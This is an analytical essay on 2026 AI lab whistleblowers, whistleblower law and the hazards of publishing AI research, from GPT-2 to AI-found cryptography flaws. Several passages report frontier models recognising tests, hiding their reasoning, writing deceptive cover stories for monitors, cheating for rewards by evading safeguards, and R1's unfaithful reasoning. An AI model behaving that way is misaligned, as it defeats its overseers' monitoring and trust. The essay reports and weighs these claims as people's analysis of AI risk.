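On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, where he had worked on pretraining, the first stage of training a model. In a series of posts he accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives", and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure they were under, not fake. Coxon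 said that researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners or skip steps in its oversight. His most specific technical claim was that models know when someone is testing them and think about it, which he called a daily fact of working with them. Outsiders can check this on released models, and developers had already described it in published reports.

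Neither company responded immediately, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). When Anthropic's leaders did respond, they mostly agreed with Coxon. paddo (*I Agree With Jacob*, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as agreeing with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", and adds that Amodei then published a plan to keep building.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. That is a longer period than Coxon's, so Hubinger's estimate only partly confirms the claim. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. His statement about the plan is more informative than anything in Coxon's posts because it describes the state of a particular piece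 of work, it comes from the person responsible for that work, and Anthropic could disprove it by producing a plan.

David Robinson controlled much of what the public learned about safety at OpenAI. He wrote the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He resigned after three and a half years and explained why in an essay that The Atlantic published on 3 October. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) recounts his argument that OpenAI works by trial and error, improving its safeguards when it finds a problem. He wrote that this approach guarantees periodic failures, and that their scale grows as the systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to operate like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough redundancy that one person's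 mistake does not lead to disaster.

Robinson directly challenges Belrose's case for feedback loops. He accepts that OpenAI learns from its failures, but thinks the failures are becoming too dangerous to learn from.

His main example, the break-in at Hugging Face, was already public. His one new factual claim was that he never met a colleague at OpenAI who had experience of making aeroplanes fly safely, running nuclear reactors without a meltdown or helping the financial system grow without collapsing. OpenAI could answer that by naming such people, if it employs any. In Bot Mutiny's account of the essay, he does not allege that any of the 12 safety reports was wrong. Such an allegation would have been easier to check than a verdict on the company's culture, and few people were better placed to make it.

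Robinson gave haste, not secrecy, as the reason he had not changed the company from inside. He and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had the chance to consider big changes. He did not blame his colleagues personally, and Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him as calling them smart people who work hard and try to make good choices.

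OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, and that it paused training or held back models when it needed to slow down. A spokesperson also listed changes in progress, including tighter security for research and testing, more work with outside evaluators and faster monitoring during training. The reply does not address his point about staff experience.

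### Anonymous warnings about unreleased models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be safely released. It draws on the year's broadest testimony, from more than two dozen anonymous sources familiar with the internal debates, some of them outside the companies. They said the models had become difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

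Two of the report's claims could in principle be checked. One is that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning entirely, or write a deceptive "cover story" for the people monitoring them. The other is that models cheat to earn rewards during training, in some cases by getting around safeguards. Mills names no model and gives no test results for either claim, so a reader can't tell how often either behaviour occurs or whether the same model did both. A reviewer with the access METR had in its pilot could look for cover stories, though a good one would be hard to recognise.

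Employees also told Mills that they feared executives would choose profit over safety, and several felt that executives no longer appreciated how severe the risks were. Testing a model cannot settle whether these employees are right, because their concerns are about executives' character and priorities.

OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The spokesperson also said that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of models, and that it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security. In the replies Mills reports, neither company denied that staff hold these fears.

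The staff were also debating whether to keep frontier models for internal use instead of releasing them. That would keep a dangerous model away from criminals, but it would also create much of the secrecy Kokotajlo warned about. Outside researchers could no longer test the newest models and would have to rely on the company's reports, its invited reviewers and whatever employees were willing to say.

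### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October OpenAI said it had fired three of those employees' colleagues, safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for mishandling sensitive information. All three had posted regularly about AI safety in the preceding weeks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026).

The researchers gave their side in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI, and according to the letter, he removed sensitive details before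 sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not describe the violations.

Unlike Coxon's warning, this dispute is about particular messages and rules. Anyone who could read what Korbak sent to METR and the policy he supposedly broke could probably settle much of it, but the public has no access to this confidential material. OpenAI may have had a good reason, since a company that wants to keep its research closed has to enforce its rules, and safety researchers can also be careless with secrets.

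Whoever is right, the case could make confidential review harder. METR depends on employees to answer its questions frankly. If they think they might be fired for an answer, and don't know exactly what they may say, they will tend to say less than the rules allow. The three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement. OpenAI could reduce employees' fear without revealing any secrets by publishing a general rule on what they may tell an invited reviewer.

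### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees who report dangers even when no law has been broken. A frontier developer may not prevent covered employees from reporting, or punish them for reporting, that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, if they reasonably believe this. The same protection applies to reports that the developer has violated the act. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model evading its developer's control. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and provide monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

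The protection is narrower than the Right to Warn signatories wanted. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so a pretraining researcher like Coxon might not qualify. It protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to the press or an outside evaluator such as METR. A general belief that a company is moving too fast would probably not count as a specific danger.

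In the European Union, a 2019 directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields, and the AI Act adds breaches of its own rules to those covered. The EU's AI Office opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025 and said that the directive's protections would apply to these reports from 2 August 2026. The protections also cover contractors and former staff. They can cover someone who goes to the press if the authorities have failed to act or the public is in imminent danger.

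The directive does not protect employees who report risks that break no rule. But the AI Act requires companies with the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a company may breach the Act just by ignoring a serious danger.

Congress had not passed an equivalent federal law by the end of 2025. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with sponsors from both parties. The bill would protect employees who report that a company has failed to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger from AI, even if the company has broken no law. It would also prevent employers from using contracts to remove that protection, so agreements like OpenAI's would do little to stop such reports.

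Employees also need to know how their own company would handle a report. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven companies in its *AI Safety Index*: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek. Only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, and it did so after its exit agreements were exposed. The seven included most of the leading developers at the time, though companies may well have changed their policies since. A published policy is weak evidence of how a company treats people. Fifteen months after the index, OpenAI was in a public dispute over whether it had fired three researchers for putting safety first.

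### How far to trust insiders

People who speak out are not a random sample of staff. Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI together employ 10,000 people, and only 3% of them think the newest models are too dangerous to release. Those 300 people would still be more than enough to supply a reporter with two dozen sources. The Axios report is therefore good evidence that some employees at both companies have this fear, but poor evidence of how common it is. The sources may not be independent either, since several could be repeating the same internal discussion.

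Silence is just as hard to interpret. People who stay may be content, afraid for their equity, or convinced that they can do more good from inside. OpenAI's exit agreements show that a company can also silence people and conceal that it has done so.

Some current employees also speak up, including Hubinger and Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI. This makes it less likely that the warnings come only from disaffected former employees. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) reports that, hours before Coxon resigned, Clark wrote that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast, and that he was not sure. However, senior people may feel safer saying such things than junior ones, and neither man had to reveal anything confidential.

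Coxon left Anthropic two months before his first equity would have vested, so he gave up money to go, although he still holds equity in OpenAI. Robinson acknowledged hiring a public relations firm but wrote that the decision to speak was his alone. These facts bear on the two men's motives, not on whether their claims are true. They matter mainly because the claims are so general that readers have little except the speaker's credibility to judge them by.

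The main weakness of the 2026 testimony as evidence about hidden mistakes is that it is so general. The companies disclosed the chain-of-thought faults, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on it, and METR disclosed the miscounted survey answer. No employee's warning has yet exposed a comparable technical error at these companies. Confidentiality may be one reason, because employees are allowed to say that they are worried but not to describe a specific error. But it is also possible that most insiders know of no serious error beyond those already public, and are worried about models that don't exist yet.

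Insiders' general judgements can still be right, as their public statements about faster AI progress proved to be when METR checked at Anthropic.

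## Evidence that publishing research creates hazards

If publishing AI research is as dangerous as supporters of closure believe, there should be cases where it did damage. It could do so in three ways. Rivals may copy a published method and catch up. Attackers may use a published model or result to harm other people. News of an advance may also make competitors hurry, even if they learn nothing about how it works.

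*Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, a 2023 literature review by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, argues that publication disproportionately benefits careless groups. Even if 90% of the groups trying to build AGI are careful, the other 10% may be the most likely to scale up whatever they read. But the review's examples are mostly guesses about effects. It says the release of OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 "likely sped up" the spread of similar models, and that a later DeepMind paper may have increased the number of groups able to build powerful ones.

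### GPT-2 and the misuse that came later

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 with a paper and the smallest of four versions. It held back the largest, which had 1.5 billion parameters, for fear that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam, phishing and abuse. It released the two middle versions in May and August and the full model on 5 November.

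When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but its outside partners had found some grounds for concern. In a Cornell survey, people gave the full model's text an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 they gave the next-largest version, which was already public. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to produce propaganda for their own ideology.

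The feared misuse was already possible in 2019. In October of that year, before the full model was out, a Harvard student named Max Weiss used GPT-2 to write 1,001 public comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme. He submitted them to a federal website, where they made up more than half of the comments, and people he tested could not tell them from human ones. Weiss then told the agency and withdrew them. Someone with worse intentions would have kept quiet, so the absence of known cases of misuse is weaker evidence than it looks.

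OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 did not keep the technology scarce for long. Two researchers from Brown University replicated the full-sized model with roughly $50,000 worth of computing and published their copy in August 2019, about six months after OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI said it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

Later models were misused in ways closer to what OpenAI had feared, although the early abuse was less dramatic than it had expected. In 2022 OpenAI wrote that it had worried most about influence operations, but the cases it had found included spam for dubious medical products and racist role play. In May 2024 it reported stopping five covert influence operations, including ones from Russia, China and Iran. None seemed to have gained much of an audience by using its models.

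Those operations used models whose weights OpenAI had never published. Keeping the weights private did not prevent the misuse, but it let OpenAI see what the accounts were doing and shut them down, which it could not have done to someone running GPT-2 at home. The episode is therefore decent evidence for controlling access to capable models, but poor evidence that publishing GPT-2 was harmful or that publishing a much stronger model would be safe.

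### Human-feedback training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) began largely as safety research. People choose the better output from each pair a model produces. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the first is trained to produce outputs that the second scores highly. The method lets developers teach a goal they can recognise but cannot write down. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a version for deep learning in 2017, and used about 900 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

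Reinforcement learning from human feedback also proved commercially valuable. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with this method to answers from the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times as large. OpenAI used the method in ChatGPT that November. Google's managers declared a "code red", according to The New York Times, and the company announced a competing chatbot within ten weeks of ChatGPT's release. Wasil and colleagues list that release among the events that appear to have accelerated AI and the hype about it.

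Critics such as Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argue that RLHF turned an awkward research tool into a product and attracted billions of dollars in investment. On this view, safety researchers removed an obstacle that had slowed the industry. They also made models look well behaved without solving the deeper problem of what a much more capable system would do.

Christiano defended the RLHF research in January 2023. He had wanted to get the simplest plausible approach working so that researchers could move on to its failures. He also expected that, without it, companies would soon have found another way to make their models useful. If safety researchers had avoided RLHF, he argued, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then faced a more abrupt change when they realised their mistake.

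Some evidence supports his claim about alternatives. In OpenAI's own 2022 comparison, people also preferred a version of GPT-3 trained only on examples of good answers, without the feedback step, to the original model. A rougher chatbot could have been built on that version. But the dispute largely depends on how much of the investment such a chatbot would have attracted, which nobody knows.

The case is limited evidence for either side of the debate over publication. OpenAI helped invent RLHF and built ChatGPT itself, so it could have launched the product without publishing a paper on the method. DeepMind researchers had co-written the 2017 paper, and several of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, so two of its main competitors already had people who knew the method. Secrecy might have slowed everyone else. OpenAI could have prevented the commercial effect only by not using the method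 or not doing the research.

### From o1 to R1

Reasoning models provide the best available measurement of how long a closed method stays ahead. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, which wrote a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI said it had trained the model by reinforcement learning but did not explain how. It also hid the raw reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

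| Event | Date | Days after o1's release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases a preview of o1 | 12 September 2024 | 0 |
| DeepSeek offers a preview of its own reasoning model | 20 November 2024 | 69 |
| Google releases an experimental reasoning model | 19 December 2024 | 98 |
| DeepSeek publishes R1's weights and method | 20 January 2025 | 130 |

R1 scored 79.8% on a well-known American mathematics competition, roughly matching o1's 79.2%. Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, published a similar method on the same day.

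OpenAI gained at most 130 days by withholding the recipe after o1's release. DeepSeek had a working model after 69 days, and even with the recipe it would have needed some weeks to train one. It also built R1 on a base model that it finished only in December, so having the recipe in September might not have brought R1 itself forward by much. A reasonable estimate of OpenAI's gain is one to four months.

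OpenAI's total lead was longer, because it had worked in secret before the release. Reuters reported on an internal project called Q* in November 2023 and later linked it to the work behind o1. R1 followed about 14 months after the first report. Most of the lead therefore came from hiding the project's results, and much less came from hiding its method after the release showed that it worked. Even that lead barely exceeds Yudkowsky's minimum of a year, and OpenAI gave up the rest of it when it decided to sell the product.

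Once DeepSeek published, the method spread very quickly. Its central experiment was simple. It gave a base model problems with answers that a program could check, rewarded correct answers and a required format, and let the model work out how to reason. On the same competition, the model's score rose from 15.6% to 71%. Within about a week, a group at Berkeley had reproduced the effect on a small arithmetic game for less than $30, and Hugging Face had begun an open project to rebuild the data and training code that DeepSeek had left out. (A small model that learns a number game is a long way from a rival to o1, and the other large developers had been working on reasoning models before R1 appeared.)

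OpenAI described GPT-3's design in a detailed paper in May 2020, but Huawei and the Korean company Naver took about a year to announce models of similar size. A published method took longer to copy than an unpublished one, presumably because few groups had the hardware, data and engineers to train such a large model. Withholding research seems to matter most for ideas that take few resources to use once someone knows them.

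R1 also affected the race. On 27 January 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. This fits the race models, in which a close rival gives the leader a reason to hurry. But ChatGPT had alarmed Google in the same way, although OpenAI had not published how to build it. A company that sells products based on closed research will set off much the same reaction.

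R1's release also helped safety researchers, because R1 displayed the raw reasoning that o1 concealed. Outsiders could therefore study whether such reasoning accurately showed how a model reached its answers. In 2025, Anthropic planted hints in test questions and found that when R1 used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only 39% of the time. DeepSeek's paper later went through peer review at *Nature*. But Cisco researchers reported that R1 failed to block any of the 50 harmful prompts they tried, and DeepSeek could not recall the copies that people had downloaded.

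### Sharing what models can do

OpenAI had revealed what o1 could do but kept its method secret. A year earlier, in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano (2023) had defended disclosing what models can do. At the time, he ran the organisation that housed ARC Evals, the group that became METR. ARC Evals had just described its tests of GPT-4 and Claude without including transcripts or details of the agents it had tested (language models set up to carry out a task through a series of actions). Christiano thought the group should eventually share much more, including test results, descriptions of strengths and weaknesses, and small improvements in agent design that were hard to separate from the results.

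His main reason is that developers who underestimate their models will take too few precautions. They may wrongly believe, for instance, that a model cannot tell a test from the real world or get around human control. Governments also respond to evidence of dangerous abilities. People who build language models already have a strong sense of what the models can do, so published results mostly inform everyone else.

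He accepted that such results could attract investment and speed up AI, but thought that some of this would be repaid. If companies make the easy improvements to agents now, fewer will be left for later. His guess was that speeding AI up by one day now would give back half a day later, when he thought that a day of safety research would be worth about twice as much. On those figures, the effect on research time is

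−1 + (0.5 × 2) = 0.

He was open to any figure from 0 to 0.9 days for the repayment, which gives a range from a loss of one day to a gain of 0.8 days. He thought the trade was even better for policy, because governments do more as AI becomes more capable. After adding the value of understanding AI better, he made "a wild guess" that the benefits of sharing were 5 to 10 times as large as the harms of acceleration.

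In the long discussion that followed the post, Habryka agreed that sharing was probably good overall but rejected part of Christiano's reasoning. Christiano had argued that progress in agents was fairly safe because they would consist of steps that people could understand. Habryka instead expected companies to train agents end to end on complicated tasks, which would make them much harder to audit. Training has since moved in the direction Habryka predicted, as o1 and R1 show. These models still wrote their reasoning in words that people could read, as Christiano had hoped. However, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI now report that the newest models sometimes hide their reasoning.

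Others raised objections that apply to capability results in general:

- Companies might compete for the highest score on a test of dangerous abilities. One reader suggested publishing only the best result across all models. A member of ARC Evals replied that it had reported how many agents completed each task, which also made it harder to compare models.
- Money spent on agents now might not be repaid later, because it would also teach developers how to get more out of the next generation of models.
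- The argument assumes that the next jump in capability will not be catastrophic. If it might be, time now could be worth more than time later.
- An evaluation might accidentally reveal a large improvement, and nobody had a plan for that.

A different commenter thought the important question was whether others would soon try the same thing anyway. Testing a dangerous kind of agent under controlled conditions is clearly useful if hobbyists are about to build one, but much harder to justify if nobody else would have thought of it. An opposing worry was that secrecy within the safety community had left its members surprised by developments that capability researchers were openly discussing.

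OpenAI's o1 announcement included charts showing that the model improved with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. This gave every rival evidence that the approach was worth pursuing. Christiano had expected the people pushing AI forward to be the least sensitive to such news. It is unknown whether the announcement influenced DeepSeek or DeepSeek had already chosen the approach, so the episode doesn't settle the argument. Christiano was also thinking mainly of tests on existing models, which probably reveal less than the first demonstration of a new method.

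In 2023, Ajeya Cotra, who later ran METR's pilot with four companies, was at Open Philanthropy and planned to fund better measurements of what language models and agents could do in the real world. She surveyed a group of specialists on whether funding this work would be good on balance. She wrote in her invitation that she expected the work to bring superhuman AI sooner but that the benefits would outweigh this, so the survey did not ask whether it would speed up AI.

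She wrote to 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time on extreme risks from AI for several years, and 30 replied. Those who agreed to be named included Christiano, Habryka, Kokotajlo, Soares, Nick Bostrom, Evan Hubinger and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

| Overall view of the funding | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Positive | 11 |
| Leaning positive | 14 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Leaning negative | 1 |
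| Negative | 0 |

The totals overstate how comfortable the agreement was, since 11 of the 30 said their first instinct was to feel torn. Soares had no idea whether the funding would help. He thought evaluations had a good chance of creating a false sense of security, and he saw no workable plan for what to do when they found something dangerous. Habryka leaned positive but would have objected to a $5 million training run for agents.

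Cotra wanted to avoid the unilateralist's curse by checking that most informed people would not want to stop her. The result holds up well on that point, because 25 of the 47 people she asked would still have been in favour even if all 17 who did not reply had been opposed. But she chose the participants, opened with her own view and did not make the survey anonymous, and her employer was a major funder in their field. Critics fairly argued that somebody independent should have run it. The survey also collected only opinions, and 30 people who have read the same arguments can agree on the size of an effect without any of them having measured it.

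### The cryptography findings of 2026

In November and December 2026, AI companies had to decide whether to publish results that could directly help attackers. Anthropic published one set in full, and Anthropic and OpenAI withheld another.

The published set concerned lattice cryptography, a leading type of "post-quantum" cryptography, meant to withstand future quantum computers. Anthropic gave the results to several outside cryptographers on 16 November and released them two weeks later. The cryptographers' assessment, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), appeared the same day. They found that the most prominent result, a theoretical quantum attack, would need vastly more computation than earlier attacks that were already far from practical. It did not compromise the current US standards. They expected someone to improve the attack soon and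 advised everyone to keep moving to post-quantum systems, at the highest security level each application could support. Other results gave them more confidence in a different type of lattice system.

CIRG also urged AI companies to report what they had tried, which cryptographic systems had resisted and how much effort they had spent on each. Reporting failed attacks is like publishing negative drug trials. A system that survived a week of attack by a frontier model deserves more trust than one that nobody has tested, but at present only the companies know which systems have survived such attacks.

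The second set concerns cryptography already in use. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to them, and would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. The companies described no immediate threat to the public and said that the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards. They did not name the affected systems.

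There are good reasons to treat the two sets differently. Nobody can carry out the lattice attack, so publishing it gives defenders time to respond. The other weaknesses are in systems that would take years to replace. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish switching several years from now and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Defenders also lose unusually little from not seeing the details, because the remedy is to adopt the post-quantum standards whatever the weakness is. Publishing the details would add a lot to the risk and almost nothing to the repair, which makes the break-even condition for openness hard to meet.

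Withholding the details still made the threat harder to assess. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) recounts that on 2 December the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The two statements may be compatible, but outsiders had no evidence to reconcile them. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even cybersecurity experts struggled to work out how serious the threat was, and that cryptocurrencies plunged. With the lattice results, by contrast, experts had a reasoned public assessment on the first day.

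The government also seems to have tried to slow the research itself. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had been telling the NSA since the summer that they were making faster progress than expected. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, partly because intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. VandeHei says it is unclear whether all of them paused. The joint statement does not mention a pause.

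Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), citing two people familiar with the matter, reports that the NSA is considering sweeping restrictions on AI-powered cryptography research. *消息称美国国家安全局拟对 AI 密码学研究实施大范围限制* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same Reuters story, adds that sources told Reuters three companies had paused, Anthropic in October and Google in November. Under the proposals, staff doing sensitive work would need security clearances, and the agency would review any major code-breaking discovery made with AI before anyone else saw it. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be compulsory or who would enforce them.

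Shafi Goldwasser, who shared the 2012 Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts secrecy about results but opposes a slowdown in research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, calls responsible disclosure essential when a discovery could threaten systems in use, since experts need time to assess it and prepare a remedy. But she argues that people trust cryptography because it has survived decades of open attack, and that nobody can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. (She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which gives her an interest in the field's growth. The argument doesn't depend on it.)

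The evidence mostly favours her distinction. Two companies independently made such discoveries within months of each other, so a third could too. IBM and the NSA kept differential cryptanalysis from academic cryptographers for about 16 years, but such a secret is unlikely to last as long when anyone with a capable model can search for it. According to one estimate in 杨's summary, Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If that is roughly right, a pause of several months could let a foreign laboratory find a weakness before American defenders knew about it.

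A pause makes more sense if theft is the main danger, because no one can steal results a company has not discovered. It might also be worthwhile for a few months while the most important systems are replaced. But if the companies can protect their results properly, that would be better, because they would still learn which systems need replacing first.

The proposed rules would also reduce the number of people able to catch a mistake. Some non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own results. The NSA has the expertise to check these discoveries but, as with DES's short key, it may have reasons to leave a weakness in place. VandeHei reports that the government already examines unreleased AI models more thoroughly than the public knew, and has rejected or pulled back several. Outsiders cannot judge whether those decisions were right.

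### Separating safety findings from capability advances

Many of these disputes would disappear if researchers could always publish safety findings and withhold capability advances. Sometimes the two are easy to separate. Hugging Face's account of the break-in did not help anyone build a better model, and the disclosures that followed showed other developers what to search for in their own records. Some papers just as clearly advance capabilities. The DeepMind paper that worried Wasil and colleagues, known as Chinchilla, showed how to divide a fixed amount of computing power between a larger model and more training data. Developers could use it to get a stronger model for the same money, but it had no particular use for safety.

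The mixed cases differ in how well the useful part comes apart from the dangerous one.

| Finding | Value for safety | Hazard | Can a developer separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of break-ins during testing | Others can look for the same failure | Small, if the report omits the technique | Yes |
| Weaknesses in current cryptography | Users know to replace their systems | Attackers learn where to look | Largely, by giving a warning without the method |
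| Tests of what agents can do | Developers and governments learn of dangers | Rivals may learn how to build better agents | Partly, by giving results without designs |
| The amount of reinforcement learning behind a training fault | Reviewers can judge how serious the fault is | Rivals learn about the training process | Only by showing it to reviewers in confidence |
| Human-feedback training | Models follow instructions better | Models become easier to sell | No |

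Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the hardest case because a model that does what people want is safer in some respects and also a better product. The same will be true of many methods that make AI more reliable. RLHF is the best example in favour of MIRI's worry that an insight about alignment might also make AI more powerful. That worry is a reason to think carefully about new methods, but it gives a company no reason to withhold a record of what went wrong with a model it has already built.

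Publishing a warning can itself create a hazard. The joint statement on cryptography showed every code-breaking agency in the world that AI could find such weaknesses, much as the release of o1 had shown DeepSeek that reasoning models worked. The companies and the government could hardly have persuaded anyone to replace their encryption without disclosing this.

Laboratories need a way to decide the mixed cases. Wasil and colleagues recommend that each one set up a review board of safety and security staff, and have researchers complete a questionnaire about catastrophic risks before they publish. The laboratory would timestamp any findings the board held back and keep them in a private repository, from which it could share them on request. The timestamp would let researchers prove they had been first, which removes one motive for rushing to publish. Leaving commercial staff off the board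 would also make it harder to suppress a paper merely because it embarrassed the company, as former DeepMind researchers say their reviewers were inclined to do.
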